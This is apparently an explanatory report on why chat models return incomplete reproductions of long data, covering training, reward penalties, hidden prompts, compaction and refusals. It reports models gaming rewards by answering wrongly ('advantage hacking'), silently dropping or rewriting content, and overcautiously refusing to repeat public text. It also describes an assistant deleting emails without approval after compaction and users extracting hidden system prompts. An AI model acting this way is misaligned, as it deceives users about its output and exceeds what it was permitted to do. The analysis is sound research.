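Developers now permit much longer answers than they did in mid-2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was limited to about 4,000 output tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, can return 64,000. Anthropic doubled this to 128,000 with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and lists the same limit for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. For Opus 5, it also offers up to 300,000 tokens in a beta version of its Batch API, which processes many requests together. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for that model. The technician's table, at 10,000 tokens, would use about 8 per cent of that.

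These limits don't indicate where a model will end an answer on its own. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked 26 models for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as a model's limit allowed if that was lower. Only seven, all from the Claude and Qwen families, met the target even in the longest tenth of their answers. Most of the others stopped far below their permitted maximum.

Some later models exceeded the ceiling of about 2,000 words that Bai and colleagues found in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, averaged 4,260 words. Small models also improved. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length score of 66.4 before any extra training, compared with 48.9 for its predecessor. The limits of the leading 2026 models are less clear. A May 2026 paper by He and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so its results do not show where GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would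 stop.

### What carries over to reproduction

In a reproduction task, the source supplies the next row and shows where the answer should end, so the model doesn't have to find more to say or judge how much it has already written, as it would with an essay. The stopping point it learned in training could still matter, because after each row the model chooses between the end-of-turn token and the first token of the next row.

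The effect of short training examples depends on what the model learns from them. Suppose the training data contain many corrected letters and reformatted lists, each a few hundred words long. From these, a model could learn to stop when the source ends or to stop after a few hundred words. A model that learned only the first rule would return 200 table rows as reliably as 20, but one that relied partly on the second might shorten long tables. Only long reproductions can teach a model which rule is right, and in the GLM-4 data at most about 180 examples of any kind had answers of more than 2,000 words.

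Some evidence suggests that models write more before stopping when they have existing material to work from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often hit the 4,000-token limit when it edited code in Aider, but averaged 176 words when He and colleagues asked for 100 sections. The instructions differed, and the model versions may have too, but a fixed word limit can't explain both results. Zhang and colleagues gave four models a hand-written outline for an 8,192-word text, and GPT-4o mini's length score rose from 1.7 to 71.9, even though an outline offers far less guidance than a source text.

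However, supplying material did not remove the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues included reference text in the prompt in a supplementary test, and most models still missed the target length by more as the target grew. This test is their closest to reproduction, but the models had to meet a word count, so it does not show whether they would have returned the reference text in full.

If a learned stopping point caused the technician's loss, the missing rows should be at the end, and longer tables should lose more. For example, tables of 200 and 400 rows might both stop near row 150. A gap in the middle would fit better with the model losing its place while copying. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the experiment by Bai and colleagues with reproduction tasks. They would train copies of one model on reproductions of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, then ask each copy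 to return much longer tables. If the copies trained with higher limits got further through the tables before stopping, the explanation would hold for reproduction too.

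## Preference training and the pressure towards shorter answers

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a chat model on preferences. They collect pairs of answers to the same request, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, picks the better answer in each pair. From these choices, a reward model learns to give every answer a score *r* such that:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

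If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 50 per cent. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73 per cent. The reward model learns only from the judges' choices, so if the judges don't check whether an answer is complete, training does little to make the model's scores reflect completeness.

Suppose that judges compare two responses to the technician's request, a full file of 200 rows and a partial file of 150. Judges who count the rows always choose the full file. Those who don't count choose the partial file 60 per cent of the time, because it is easier to look through. If nobody counts, the reward model learns to score the partial file higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41 points. The partial file keeps its lead as long as fewer than one judge in six counts the rows. These figures are invented, but they show that a few careful judges may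 not be enough to make the reward model favour the full file.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state the standard result for where such training would end in theory:

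new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*r* ÷ β)

β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.41 points multiplies the odds of the partial file by about 58. If the original model returned the partial file in 2 per cent of cases and the full file in the rest, the trained model would return the partial file in 54 per cent. Real training may stop well short of this, but a slight preference among judges can still lead the model to return partial files frequently.

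### The bias towards longer answers

Most early evidence about real reward models contradicts this account, because the models gave higher scores to longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. Training on one set, WebGPT, which contains human judgements of answers to open questions, raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. Answers of similar length from before and after training received nearly the same reward, and only 2 per cent of the total gain in reward came from anything other than length. In the other two sets, that share was 27 and 53 per cent.

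Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when the real reward model was used. Length alone does not explain the preference, since picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text but a win rate of only 48 per cent. They suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

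A reward model biased towards longer answers would score the 200-row file above the 150-row file without counting the rows. If current reward models all behaved like those of 2023, preference training would tend to prevent silent shortening. However, the answers in these experiments averaged at most a few hundred tokens, so the results don't show whether the bias extends to a file of 10,000 tokens.

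### Correcting the bias

Researchers have since proposed many corrections for length bias, which push towards shorter answers. One is to balance the preference data so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward went from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's agreement with the judges fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because most of what it had learned was to favour length. Without length as a signal, a reward model that cannot count rows has no basis for preferring an answer with 200 rows to one with 150.

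A more direct correction is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a recent reward model, repeating each run four times. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank by 17 per cent, from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. The same training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy at its original level, so the penalty caused the fall.

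Meanwhile, the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, although fewer of them were correct. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where training against one bias leads the model to exploit another. Cautious wording takes up tokens, and reward models tend to score confident wording highly, so dropping the caution raises the reward in two ways. The experiment didn't include a reproduction task, but by extrapolation, the same combination could favour a short file that opens with "All 200 rows are below".

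Correcting a reward model for length bias can also go too far and make it favour shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that adjusts a reward model's scores afterwards so that length no longer predicts them. Over a whole set of everyday requests, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same request, however, all four leading reward models they tested now favoured the shorter ones, and three had a stronger length preference than before the correction. An average over many requests can hide this because some requests call for much longer answers than others. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the corrected reward models favoured longer answers instead, so the direction of the remaining bias depends on the type of request.

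Some reward models may now favour brevity even before anyone adjusts their scores. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2026 work led by Fein in which leading reward models' length preference had reversed. As a result, a correct but wordy maths solution was less likely to beat a wrong but concise one. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers having selected preference data by length. If the reversal is widespread, the evidence from 2023 is a poor guide to current models.

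Developers could easily miss such effects. They usually test a reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but a chat model trained with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overshoots. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to establish that it had worked. Developers have to examine what the model writes after training, which for silent shortening would mean giving it long documents to reproduce.

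### What a judge notices

Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Say Less, Mean Better* of how a judge weighs a missing ending against missing content. Their system, MinimalLM, uses no preference training. It tells a model to answer completely within about 200 words and adds a stop-token controller like their earlier one, except that the new one can act only at the end of a sentence or a closed structure, such as a code block. They tested it with three small open models on 330 questions, and another model, Phi-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

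| Answers | Average score | Content of the original answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.42 | 100% |
| MinimalLM, 47.6% fewer tokens | 8.04 | 37% |
| Original, cut off to save as many tokens | 6.46 | 58% |

Truncated versions of the original answers scored almost two points lower than the full ones, while MinimalLM's shorter answers scored less than 0.4 points lower, even though they kept less of the original content. This is reasonable for open questions, where a new 200-word explanation can be just as good as a longer one even if it makes different points. In a reproduction task, however, the original is the standard, so keeping 37 per cent of it would be a serious failure.

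Phi-4's agreement with human readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 on whether an answer had been cut off but only 0.26 on whether content was missing. If a judge like this labelled preference data, the reward model would get a clear signal to avoid broken endings and a very noisy one about completeness. But Phi-4 erred by reporting too many gaps. It found missing parts in 22.9 per cent of MinimalLM's answers, whereas human readers found none in a sample of 24. The study therefore shows that this judge could not identify omissions reliably, but not that judges overlook them.

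### A fixed price per token

Developers do not always need a reward model. If a program can check an answer, as with many maths problems, they can reward correctness directly. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, tested such a reward with a length penalty:

reward = 1[correct] − λ × length

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, length is in tokens, and λ was 0.005. With this λ, being correct is worth as much as saving 200 tokens. Applied to outputs of different lengths, the formula gives these scores:

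| Output | Tokens | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical maths solution | 78 | yes | 0.61 |
| Wrong reply | 40 | no | −0.2 |
| Complete table | 4,000 | yes | −19 |
| Technician's file, 150 rows | 7,500 | no | −37.5 |
| Technician's file, 200 rows | 10,000 | yes | −49 |

The short wrong reply scores far higher than the complete table, and the incomplete file scores higher than the complete one. These scores are an illustration and don't describe any commercial model. Xie and colleagues used this λ for maths solutions of about 78 tokens, and applying it to long tables would be an obvious mistake. The companies that make the leading chat models don't publish their full reward functions, so outsiders can't tell whether they include a length penalty, how large it is, or which tasks it covers.

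*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that any fixed penalty per token makes a model stop too early. If Acc(*L*) is the accuracy at length *L* and λ is the penalty per token, training maximises Acc(*L*) − λ*L*. The best length under this objective is where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy, so the model stops while longer answers would still be more accurate.

The argument depends on accuracy levelling off gradually, as it might when a model works on a maths problem. If a model is copying a table and the score is recall, each token adds the same amount until the table is complete, and further tokens add nothing. For the technician's 10,000-token file, that amount is 1/10,000, so the best answer is the whole file if the per-token penalty λ is below 0.0001 and an empty answer if λ is above it. In general, a fixed λ makes it worthwhile to reproduce documents of up to 1/λ tokens and no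 longer. A penalty could therefore be harmless for every short document in a test and still discourage the model from reproducing long ones.

Even a very small λ can matter under some training methods. Many of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same request. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers are correct, the subtraction cancels the correctness term and leaves only differences in length. The division then cancels λ, so a tiny penalty has the same effect on that group as a large one.

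Training that favours the shortest correct answer would initially be harmless for complete tables, because the shortest version might only have fewer spaces. But if the checking program accepts a file with one row missing, or with "repaired" in place of a full maintenance note, training will favour that file because it is shorter.

### When compression goes too far

Xie and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward above, as a baseline for their own method. After 50 training steps, its average GSM8K answer shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. Accuracy also fell on the three other maths tests they used. Yet the average reward on GSM8K works out higher after training, rising from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the length penalty fell by more than the accuracy did.

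Shorter answers also came with lower accuracy, though the loss was smaller, when Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model and a different kind of penalty in *Implicit Compression Regularization*. The penalty, which they trace to the Kimi k1.5 model, compares each answer with others to the same question. Over seven maths tests, it reduced Qwen3-8B's average answer from 9,250 to 3,967 tokens and its accuracy from 68.9 to 64.4 per cent. Training without any length penalty also shortened answers, to 5,998 tokens, but raised accuracy to 70.6 per cent. When they increased the weight of the penalty, answers shrank faster and accuracy fell further for the same reduction in length.

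The decline can be sudden. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that too large a length penalty can reduce the reward for a long correct answer to almost zero, so the model writes such answers less often. Once its answers are too short for it to solve the problems, accuracy collapses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes similar collapses early in training.

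Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, tried to prevent this by penalising length only on problems that the model had already mastered. The model attempted each problem several times, eight in the main experiment. If every attempt was correct, the penalty applied to those longer than the group's median length. Even so, accuracy collapsed in every experiment that ran for long enough, because the model learned to give a wrong answer without any reasoning.

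Li and colleagues interpret the collapse in accuracy as "advantage hacking". If all the attempts in a group are correct, the penalty makes the longer ones count as worse than average. The model can avoid this penalty by failing, because when all the attempts are wrong they receive equal rewards and training does not discourage any of them. The formula never rewards a wrong answer more than a correct one, so the incentive must come from the comparison within each group. They recommend stopping training when accuracy first shows a sustained decline, before it collapses.

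### Penalties that preserve accuracy

Some researchers argue that such losses are avoidable. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They used one of the crudest penalties possible, a reward of zero for any answer over a fixed limit, such as 4,000 tokens. Their method, also called DLER, cut the model's average output by more than 70 per cent and fully restored its accuracy on AIME-24, a set of competition maths problems.

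They attribute earlier losses to the optimisation method and changed it in three ways. First, they divided by the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions, because GRPO's per-question calculation became unreliable when the limit cut off many answers. Second, they allowed larger increases in the probability of rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Third, they discarded questions on which all 16 attempts failed or all succeeded. Near the start of training, almost half of the questions had no successful attempt, often because every answer was too long.

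*LACONIC* (2026) achieved a similar result by training against a token budget. It shortened the output of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small maths model, by 52 per cent with almost no change in accuracy. Wang and colleagues also avoided a loss of accuracy by rewarding the shortest correct answer in each group, without a separate length penalty.

| Training | Model | Change in output length | Change in accuracy |
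|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per token (Xie and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | −63% | −18.3 points |
| Penalty relative to the group (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −57% | −4.5 points |
| Penalty on mastered problems only, stopped early (Li and colleagues) | MiMo-7B-RL | −37.5% | −2.7 points |
| Reward for the shortest correct answer (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −45% | +2.8 points |
| Token budget (*LACONIC*) | DeepScaleR-1.5B | −52% | almost none |
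| Fixed limit with improved optimisation (Liu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-7B | more than −70% | none |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a length penalty need not reduce accuracy in mathematical reasoning. However, when Liu and colleagues used DLER with a small public data set, accuracy fell on some tasks, and they had to combine the new model's weights with the original's to recover it.

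DLER's success might not carry over to long documents. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, every complete version of the technician's 10,000-token file would receive a reward of zero. If all 16 attempts were complete, the method would discard the request, and the model would learn nothing from it. If one attempt stayed under the limit by leaving out rows, and a weak check accepted it, only that attempt would earn a reward.

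### From reasoning to reproduction

None of the studies cited here changes the preference data or the length penalty and then measures how much of a source document the model reproduces. They concern mathematical reasoning and open-ended questions, where a shorter answer can be just as good.

Wang and colleagues found that at the start of training, shorter solutions to a reasoning problem were more likely to be correct than longer ones, so the model had redundant steps to remove. This advantage shrank as training continued. They propose that once longer solutions are more accurate, further compression will probably remove useful reasoning. A complete copy of data has nothing redundant to remove apart from spaces and similar formatting, so every row left out lowers recall.

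The check on correctness therefore matters more than the form of the length penalty. If a program compared every row with the source and rejected any incomplete file, a method that rewards the shortest correct answer could only reward complete files. With a fixed penalty per token, a short wrong answer can still outscore a long correct one. If a human or model judge reads only the first few rows, even a moderate preference for brevity could favour omissions.

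A penalty could affect reproduction even if the training data contained no reproduction tasks. Li and colleagues applied their penalty only to maths problems, but the model's output also shrank by 32 per cent on programming tasks, 33 per cent on general-knowledge questions and 23 per cent on a test of following instructions. Accuracy rose slightly on all three. These lengths include the reasoning before the final answer, so the final answers may have shrunk much less. None of the tests requires the model to return a long source in full. The result makes it plausible that brevity learned on one task spreads to others, but it doesn't show that the model would drop rows from a table.

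For commercial chat models, the evidence is weaker still. The short answers that Ma and Liu observed could also come from a verbosity setting, which requires no change to the model's training, or from a stopping point learned from short examples. Preference training may even lengthen some answers and shorten others, if a reward model that favours long answers scores ordinary conversation while a length penalty applies to maths and programming. Its effect on a 200-row table would then depend on whether the model had learned to associate such a request with the reward for length or with the penalty.

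## Hidden instructions and limits in the product around the model

A chat model rarely receives only what the user typed. A product such as ChatGPT, or a hospital's own assistant built on an API, can add hidden instructions, earlier messages, and text from uploaded files or web pages. The product may also run a separate filter over the answer. The same model could therefore return all 200 rows of a table in one product and 150 in another.

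Suppose the product passes on only 160 of the technician's 200 rows. Recall then can't exceed 0.8 unless the model guesses missing rows correctly. If the model leaves out ten more, the technician again gets 150 correct rows. Because 40 of the 50 missing rows never reached the model, better training or a higher output limit would recover at most the other ten.

### Verbosity settings

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, lets developers choose low, medium or high verbosity, with medium as the default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the setting as a hint to the model to be "more or less expansive". To illustrate this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, two requests at each level. The table shows the number of output tokens.

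| Request | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A program that sorts a million random numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

These counts appear to include hidden reasoning, because the low-verbosity program has only 14 lines of code. At medium verbosity, the program also checked that the numbers were in order, and the model added notes. At high verbosity, the model offered two sorting methods and several usage examples. The request didn't call for any of these additions, so even the shortest answer was complete.

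OpenAI concludes that the setting changes length and depth "while preserving correctness", but one answer per level for each request is too little to establish that. Both requests also involve writing new text. A table has no optional explanations to remove, so a model that applied the setting correctly would return as many rows at low verbosity as at high, but the guide doesn't test this.

### Instructions that users extracted

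OpenAI also adds instructions that developers don't see. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through the API. The model answered correctly even when his own system prompt didn't mention the date, so OpenAI must have been adding at least the date.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to output what seemed to be the rest of the hidden text. One line set the "desired oververbosity" of the final answer to 3, on a scale where 1 meant only the content needed to satisfy the request and 10 meant as much detail as possible. Under these instructions, 3 was a default, and the model had to defer to any length requirement from the user or developer.

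Willison couldn't confirm the text but suspected it was accurate, because similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity without mentioning a number, the reply was "about 3/10". This supports Hughes's version to some extent, although a model's description of its own settings can be made up.

A user on OpenAI's developer forum gives a similar report about GPT-5.1, the next version, in the thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*. The user lists hidden text that sets low, medium and high verbosity to 1, 2 and 5 on the same scale. The user also says OpenAI added a fixed instruction to be "concise and information-dense" and to give depth, examples or extended explanations only on request. The account is unverified. If both reports are accurate, the default fell from 3 to 2 between the two models.

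Neither extracted text tells the model to drop rows. Even the minimal content that satisfies a request for 200 rows includes all 200, and rows are not examples or extended explanations. But a model trained to write less whenever the verbosity level is low might do so even when asked to reproduce data. A researcher could test this by submitting the same table at every verbosity level and counting the rows in each answer.

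GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, so these texts may not resemble what current models receive. OpenAI has continued to adjust answer length since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant produced fewer overly long responses. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of later announcements, describes an October 2026 update that made GPT-6 more concise in ChatGPT's Chat mode for people on the Free and Go plans or without an account. On the Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI changed only the model that ChatGPT can switch to once a user reaches the GPT-6 message limit. Two colleagues on different plans could therefore submit the same table on the same day and get answers from different models.

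Some of these changes are brief or accidental. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini intended to improve the length of responses, but withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. In January 2026, the company accidentally lowered a setting for how long GPT-5.2 reasons, and restored it on 4 February. That setting doesn't control the length of the final answer, but the mistake shows that a product can behave differently for weeks without anyone having decided to change it.

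### Which instruction prevails

OpenAI publishes the rules that its models should follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its version of 27 October, ranks instructions by authority:

1. root rules, which no message can override
2. system-level rules and messages, which come from OpenAI
3. messages from the developer of an application
4. messages from the user
5. guidelines, which context alone can override

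Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that it may insert system messages that developers may not know about. It promises to be transparent when these messages significantly change a model's behaviour, but it makes that promise for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, whereas Willison found the hidden date in the API.

Suppose the hospital's developer has written "keep every answer under 300 words", and the technician asks for all 200 rows. The developer has more authority, so a model that follows the rules should keep its answer short. This could look like laziness to the technician, who can't see the developer's message. Rewording the request wouldn't help, but the developer could fix this by deleting that line.

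The October 2025 version is less clear about whether the model must announce the gap. It requires the model to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction, and then to follow the remaining instructions or refuse if it can't proceed. But it also requires the model to typically ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. A developer's word limit could fall under either rule.

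The requirement is clearer when the answer exceeds the model's output limit. At 50 tokens per row, a limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room for 80 rows. If the table is longer, the model should say that it can't return the whole table, and it could offer the 80 rows that fit. It has to know the limit to do this before it runs out of room. The *Model Spec* describes a `max_tokens` setting in system and developer messages that could provide it, but OpenAI was still building support for such settings.

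OpenAI has revised the document three times since then. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, because the form of an answer should depend on each user's preferences. Advice on length in an older version may no longer apply. Thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged.

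OpenAI's emphasis on intent could either encourage or discourage shortening. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains that models should understand what people want and not just follow instructions literally. A model might therefore return only a sample of a 200-row table, on the assumption that nobody wants to read it all. However, thezvi notes that the revision discusses following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and a request for every row is explicit.

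In an example Infobae takes from the document, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. By the same reasoning, a model that shortens data because it assumes a sample is enough should make that assumption visible. But OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, so its rules are not evidence of how the models behave.

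### Material that never reaches the model

Users often upload a file or give a link instead of pasting text. The model then depends on a tool, a program that fetches the material. According to the *Model Spec*, the model writes a request to the tool, the product adds the tool's response to the conversation as a new message, and the model continues from there. Anything the tool leaves out is missing from the conversation.

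A file reader, for example, might return a fixed amount of text at a time. If the first response contains 120 rows of a 200-row table, the model has to call the tool again for the other 80. If it doesn't, it can copy everything it has received and still reproduce only 60 per cent of the table. The end of the file will be missing, as it would be if the model had stopped early.

For long documents, a product may search for relevant excerpts instead. It divides the file into passages, compares each one with the user's request, and gives the model the closest matches. This works well for a question such as "What did the defibrillator in the east wing cost?", because one passage contains the answer. A request for every row requires all the passages. If each passage holds 20 rows and the product supplies only five passages, the model receives 100 of the file's 200 rows, and recall can't exceed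 0.5. Those rows may come from different parts of the file, so the gaps can appear anywhere.

A web tool can cause a different kind of loss if it passes the page through a second model and returns only a summary. Suppose the technician's table is on an internal web page and the summary lists the device types with an average price for each. The chat model could copy every figure in the summary correctly and still be unable to reproduce the table, because it never received the individual rows. Asking it to try again would not help unless the tool returned the original page.

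OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 says that when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT truncates it, giving priority to "the newest and most relevant information". It adds that the user may not know this has happened or which parts the model can still access. If the technician pasted the table early in a long conversation, part of it could be gone by the time they ask for the JSON file.

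In all these cases, the stop reason can be the one for a normal ending. The response may also contain no placeholder or apology, because nothing in the model's context shows that data is missing. The product could prevent this by adding a notice such as "rows 1 to 120 of 200" to the tool's response.

### Compaction

Some products replace earlier messages with a summary instead of deleting them. This is called compaction. It typically starts when the conversation reaches a set share of the context window:

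conversation length ≥ α × maximum context length

With α = 0.8 and a window of 128,000 tokens, compaction would start at about 102,000 tokens. OpenAI's release notes from November 2025 describe compaction as the feature that lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, work across multiple context windows.

After compaction, the model works from the summary. If the summary contains only "the user supplied an inventory of 200 devices", the model can't reproduce any of the rows, because the original table is no longer in its context. It could recover them only if the product had saved the table in a file that the model could open. The summary may still include the task, so the model might try to write the JSON file from whatever details remain.

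*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a related loss, that of "side constraints", which are users' instructions about how to carry out a task rather than the task itself. An example is "Return every row and never use placeholders". A product that loses this instruction could leave the model with the right task but no instruction to avoid shortcuts.

Their first experiment used gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, as an assistant that could list, read and delete emails. They told it to suggest deletions but added, "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

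The assistant deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had kept the constraint in only 25 sessions. The assistant broke the rule in two of those (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, violations fell to 13, so restoring a lost instruction helped but did not guarantee that the model would follow it.

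The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of telling the assistant to continue. They may therefore be less independent than 100 separate conversations, and the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into 50 long contexts from each of three sources: ordinary chats, conversations with tool use, and long research tasks. In the main setting, each context had about 100,000 tokens and the constraint appeared once, in the first user message. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the constraint's meaning was still present after compaction. On average, 17 per cent of the constraints survived.

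The average covers very different methods. Keeping only the five most recent messages preserved almost none of the constraints, as expected, since the constraints appeared at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, tested with contexts of 220,000 tokens, preserved up to 98 per cent of them in one setting but only 6.7 per cent in another. The ordinary chats gave the worst results. The researchers had joined an average of 128 separate conversations to bring each of these contexts to 100,000 tokens, so an instruction from the first conversation could easily seem irrelevant.

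The loss also occurs outside artificial contexts. The researchers examined 126 constraints that already existed in GitHub issues (reports of software problems), along with the records of models working on those issues. No method preserved more than 28.6 per cent of the constraints.

Constraints survived more often in short conversations, and retention reached about 90 per cent in the tool-use conversations at 10,000 tokens. When the input grew tenfold, the summary stayed between 0.84 and 1.28 times its length for the shorter input, so it had much less room for each detail.

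In the tool-use conversations, opening a constraint with "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 24.4 to 38.3 per cent for one of the better compaction methods. Most methods also preserved constraints better when they appeared near the end of the conversation. A user who wants complete output could therefore ask for it again late in a long conversation, although even the emphasised constraints were lost most of the time.

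The study did not measure how much of a table survives summarization, and its results could be too optimistic as an estimate of that. GPT-5.4 counted a constraint as present if the summary conveyed its meaning, but a summary could convey the gist of a maintenance note and still lose its details. A constraint is also only a sentence or two long, far shorter than the technician's table.

Wang and colleagues greatly reduced the loss of instructions by storing them separately. A small model read each user message and copied any constraint to a list, which the software attached to the summary. More than 90 per cent of the constraints survived in all three types of conversation. An instruction to return every row would probably survive too, but the list would not contain the rows themselves. If a product compacts a conversation more than once, it creates each later summary partly from an earlier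 one, which can lose more information.

### Limits on repeating text

Even when the full source is in the context, a model may decline to repeat it because of rules about copyright, violence, personal data or unverified claims. Since the user already has the text, withholding it may leave the file incomplete without protecting anyone.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They sent models "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a Wikipedia page, and did the same in Chinese with DeepSeek. The 3,121 pages covered social issues and had a median length of about 19,000 characters, roughly half the length of the technician's JSON file. They repeated the test about every two weeks in the summer of 2025, so they could also see whether a model treated the same page differently over time.

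| Model | Refusals | Pages sometimes refused and sometimes answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 1.99% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 0.10% |

GPT-4.1 most often gave length as its reason for refusing. When it did, the researchers cut the page to its first 19,000 characters and tried again, but length was still the stated reason for 69.8 per cent of its refusals, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its "extraordinary length and complexity". The page was longer than 97 per cent of the others, but the model repeated a longer one in more than 380 cases. A fixed length limit can't explain this pattern, and Dai and colleagues don't assume that the stated reasons are the real causes.

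Some refusals cited copyright. Wikipedia's licences permit reproduction with attribution, so the researchers considered these refusals overly cautious. A model often can't tell from a text who owns it or what the user may do with it, so it could refuse to correct the spelling in a company's own manual just as it could refuse to copy another company's manual. GPT-5 more often cited other risks. It declined to repeat a page on ethnic stereotypes because of derogatory content, and a page listing people accused of sexual misconduct because the allegations could be defamatory. Both times it offered a neutral summary or overview instead.

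These refusals are open, but the researchers also describe less open responses. Models condensed the text, removed passages or replaced them with other content. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead stated that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". Models also commonly agreed to repeat the whole text, stopped partway, and then explained the interruption or invited the user to ask for more. This shortening is announced, but Dai and colleagues call it deceptive because the model had first agreed to the full request.

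In September 2025, OpenAI replaced refusals in its *Model Spec* with "safe completion", in which a model gives as much help as it safely can. The company expected this to make responses more helpful and transparent, but Dai and colleagues argue that such partial answers can hide the fact that a model has withheld something. When the task is to reproduce data, that depends on whether the model marks what it removed. If a hospital's incident log comes back with "description of injury removed" in row 40, a reader can restore the entry from the original, but if the model rewrites the row without comment, the reader may mistake the milder version for the hospital's own record.

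The audit can't show how often models shortened a page silently. Its software found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers had collected by reading the first three sentences of responses. An answer that began correctly and then omitted a paragraph would not count as a refusal. Models may therefore have shortened some of the 96 to 99 per cent of pages that the table doesn't count as refused.

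After refusals on abortion-related topics increased, the researchers sent the page "Abortion" to GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It openly refused 88 times, and the other 12 times it failed to repeat the text but did not say it was refusing. It never refused the control page, "Skilled worker", in 100 attempts. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. One successful reproduction is therefore weak evidence that the same model will return the same text in full the next time.

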